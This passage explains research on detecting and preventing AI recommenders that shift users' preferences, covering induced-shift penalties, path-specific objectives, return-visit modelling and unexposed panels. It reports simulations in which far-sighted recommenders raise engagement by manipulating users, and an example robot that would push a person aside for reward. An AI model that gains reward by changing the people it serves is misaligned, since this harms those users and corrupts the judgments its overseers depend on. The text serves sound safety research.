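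Some of the changes looked more systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between gap and agreement). Participants whose answers were relatively stable tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. This might reflect fatigue, which a system should ignore, or people working out what they cared about, which it should respect. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

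Before-and-after comparisons of an overseer's judgment need a control group that answers the same questions on the same schedule. Without one, a developer might blame the AI system when people simplify their judgments because they have answered dozens of similar questions. Asking some questions twice in one session also helps, because differences between the two answers measure noise, and any additional differences between sessions suggest a real change. Keswani and colleagues studied laypeople making hypothetical decisions over about a week, and they expect that preferences might change more over longer periods.

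### Predicting a shift before deployment

A panel can detect a shift only after it has happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict the shifts a new recommender would cause and train it to avoid them.

The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers hₜ and an item as another list x, so that hₜ·x is the item's value to the user. The platform never observes hₜ. It logs only the *slates* (the sets of items it offered) and the user's choices from them. The method has four steps.

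1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network takes a user's history and estimates the probability of each possible set of next preferences. A *choice model*, a formula for how preferences lead to choices, converts these estimates into probabilities for the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.
2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The computer draws preferences from the network's estimate, lets the new recommender offer a slate, draws a choice, adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs show how users' preferences would probably develop.
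3. **Compare the result with "safe" preferences.** One set of safe preferences is the user's initial ones, h₀. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.
4. **Train with a penalty.** The recommender earns less when its users' choices are worth less by the safe preferences than by their current ones.

The choice model is

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β·h·x)

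where β measures how consistently people choose what they value. Averaging this over the possible preferences gives the prediction in the first step:

P(choice | history, slate) = Σₕ P(choice | h, slate) × P(h | history)

The penalty uses the following distance, where xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t under the new recommender:

D = expected value of Σₜ (hₜ·xₜ − hₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ)

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes and items are arrows of length one. Suppose a user's taste has turned by 60 degrees. An item that matches the new taste exactly is worth 1 to the user now and 0.5 by the original taste, so it adds 0.5 to the distance. If the user instead chooses an item halfway between the two tastes, it has the same value under both, and the distance doesn't grow. The penalty therefore limits a shift's effect on the user's choices, and it is zero for a shift that the original user would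 not have minded.

Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to the current, initial and random-feed preferences, which is equivalent to subtracting one third of each distance from engagement. They used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, since random slates at least don't reflect any aim of the system. Like any baseline of this kind, this one can keep preferences on a bad course as well as a good one.

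### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. The users' preferences were directions on a circle and began close together. At each step, users moved toward preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy, but also gave weight to their current ones. The researchers deliberately made users choose more consistently in some regions of the circle, which made them more profitable there, so that a far-sighted recommender would gain from shifting users' preferences.

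The table shows the average total scores of far-sighted and short-sighted recommenders over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Far-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
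| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, far-sighted training raised engagement to 7.49, but the users' choices scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28 and the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement was about 30 percent lower, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a commercial platform probably would not. The short-sighted recommender without a penalty also shifted preferences, though less, so a short horizon did not solve the problem here either.

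The combined score of 16.05 is the sum of the three terms that the penalized recommender was trained to maximize, whereas the unpenalized one was trained on only one of them. The score is therefore not independent evidence that users were better off. The result shows that the training worked and how much it reduced engagement. The simulation can't show whether the sum is a good measure of users' interests.

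These recommenders also trained on the true simulated users, which a real platform could not do safely. The researchers repeated the test with recommenders trained only on the learned user model, and the true users still scored the penalized recommender far higher (15.52 compared with 3.36). The learned model also ranked the two correctly, but it gave the unpenalized recommender a score of 7.17, more than twice what the true users gave it. A platform that relied on these estimates would have picked the better recommender but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

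The assumed choice model matters because the same clicks can come from a strong preference followed erratically or a weak one followed consistently. In the formula, choices depend only on the product of β and h. In the tests, estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong, and errors in predicting choices were a useful sign of the mistake. Real users' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and Carroll and colleagues expect that learning such effects could require far more data, from more varied recommenders.

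### Removing the gain from changing people

A penalty on predicted shifts in the overseer's judgment discourages welcome shifts too. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims more narrowly to stop a system from benefiting when it changes people.

An action can raise a system's reward along several causal paths, some of which run through changes in the person. Let U(a, h) be the total reward when the system takes action a and the person's state follows the course h. Ordinary training maximizes U(a, h(a)), where h(a) is the course that results from the action. A *path-specific objective* replaces it with

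U(a, h(ā))

where ā is a default action. The system gets credit for what its action does to the rest of the world, but the calculation treats the person as if they had developed as they would have under the default.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes the person. Under a path-specific objective, the reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the robot does, so pushing earns nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

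Bob's case from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* can illustrate what this protects and what it leaves out, though neither paper applies it to him. The system no longer counts the later enthusiasm of Bob's converted self, so it leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if a friend has already converted him, his present scores favour conspiracy theories, and the system shows him one at every step. It gains nothing from keeping him converted, but the result is the same as in reward lock-in. The influence incentive therefore remains, with the change in Bob as a side effect.

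Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a *delicate* part of the world safe only if it is also *stable*. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. It is stable if side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter pressure from many directions, but they also give a counterexample in which the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalize them.

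The researchers tested the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which an outer loop copies the recommenders with the best scores. They tried three versions, which computed these scores as if users' preferences had stayed fixed, had developed under a random recommender, or had followed a simple rule. All three slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but none stopped it, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, which is a problem for any method that uses a random feed to represent no influence. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had proposed as a remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate and users then saw more of the same topics.

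The method requires a designer to draw a causal diagram, decide which parts of it are delicate, observe the person's beliefs or preferences at least partly, and estimate how those would have developed under the default. Experiments generally can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, because the calculation combines the effects of seeing the recommendations with the mind of someone who didn't see them, and no experiment can put one person in both conditions. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions, and errors in either directly affect the score.

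### Using return visits to separate impulse from value

Clicks can mislead a system even if nobody's preferences have changed, because people click on things they don't value. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct for this by looking at when users come back. System 2 is a psychological term for slow, deliberate decision-making, as opposed to the fast, impulsive System 1. The paper assumes that "moreish" content, which people find hard to stop consuming, increases return visits only briefly, while useful content does so for longer.

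They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which every visit temporarily raises the chance of another. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where the sum runs over all past visits t′ and μ is the background rate. The number α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session triggers directly through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness. Each depends on how well the content of the session matches the user's impulsive or considered tastes. The impulsive effect fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

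With the rates from the paper's experiments (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1) and both α's set to 0.25, the impulsive effect immediately after a visit is 1.00 and the useful effect is 0.25. One unit of time later, they are about 0.02 and 0.09. Returns therefore mostly indicate impulse at first and value later. By comparing many sessions with different content, the method estimates both impulsive and considered tastes, so the platform can rank items by the considered ones alone.

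Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will recover both sets of tastes under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, because otherwise the data determine only the sum of α₁ and α₂. The sessions must cover every dimension of content. The content shown must also not depend on when the user visited before, which is hard to guarantee on a platform that personalizes its feed from each user's history.

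In tests on synthetic data, ranking by the estimated considered tastes achieved the highest utility possible. Ranking by a mixture of impulsive and considered tastes, used as a stand-in for engagement, lost about half that utility once the two were even slightly opposed. The data came from the same model that the method assumes, so the tests don't show whether real people behave this way. In the experiment that varied the fading rates, the estimates used about a million sessions for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce as many. The researchers suggest pooling users who seem to behave alike, but that requires judging who is alike before knowing their tastes.

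This method separates impulse from considered preference at a given time, but it doesn't detect lasting changes in what someone considers valuable, because it treats a user's considered tastes as fixed. It also doesn't model long-term addiction. If a feed gave someone a lasting appetite for conspiracy theories, they would keep coming back for years, and the method would count their visits as evidence of value.

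### What each method catches and what it costs

| Method | Shifts it can catch or limit | Shifts it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed panel | Differences between the judgments of users and non-users, whatever the cause | Shifts that have also reached the panel | People who go without the system, and large samples for small shifts |
| Penalty on predicted shifts | Departures from initial or random-feed preferences, including side effects | Shifts that the learned user model fails to predict | About 30 percent of engagement in simulation, and some welcome changes |
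| Path-specific objective | Shifts that pay only because they change the person | Side effects | A causal model of the person and a way to simulate the default |
| Return visits | Short-lived impulses that inflate engagement | Lasting changes in what people value | Very long records of visits and varied content |

The last three methods depend on a model of how people change or choose, and their developers tested them only on simulated users. The panel needs no such model. It is also the easiest method to apply to language models, because a developer can show any answer to a new group of people, whereas simulating how a long conversation changes someone's preferences is much harder. But a panel only measures a shift, so someone still has to decide what to do about it.

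The methods are more useful together. A platform could penalize predicted shifts while keeping a randomly chosen group of users on its old recommender, then question both groups on the same schedule. If users of the new recommender shifted further from the comparison group than the learned model predicted, the platform would know that the penalty was based on a bad estimate. This kind of check could have exposed the overestimate of 7.17 in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues. The platform would have to set the comparison group aside before releasing the new recommender to everyone, because people who have already used it can't serve as an unexposed group.
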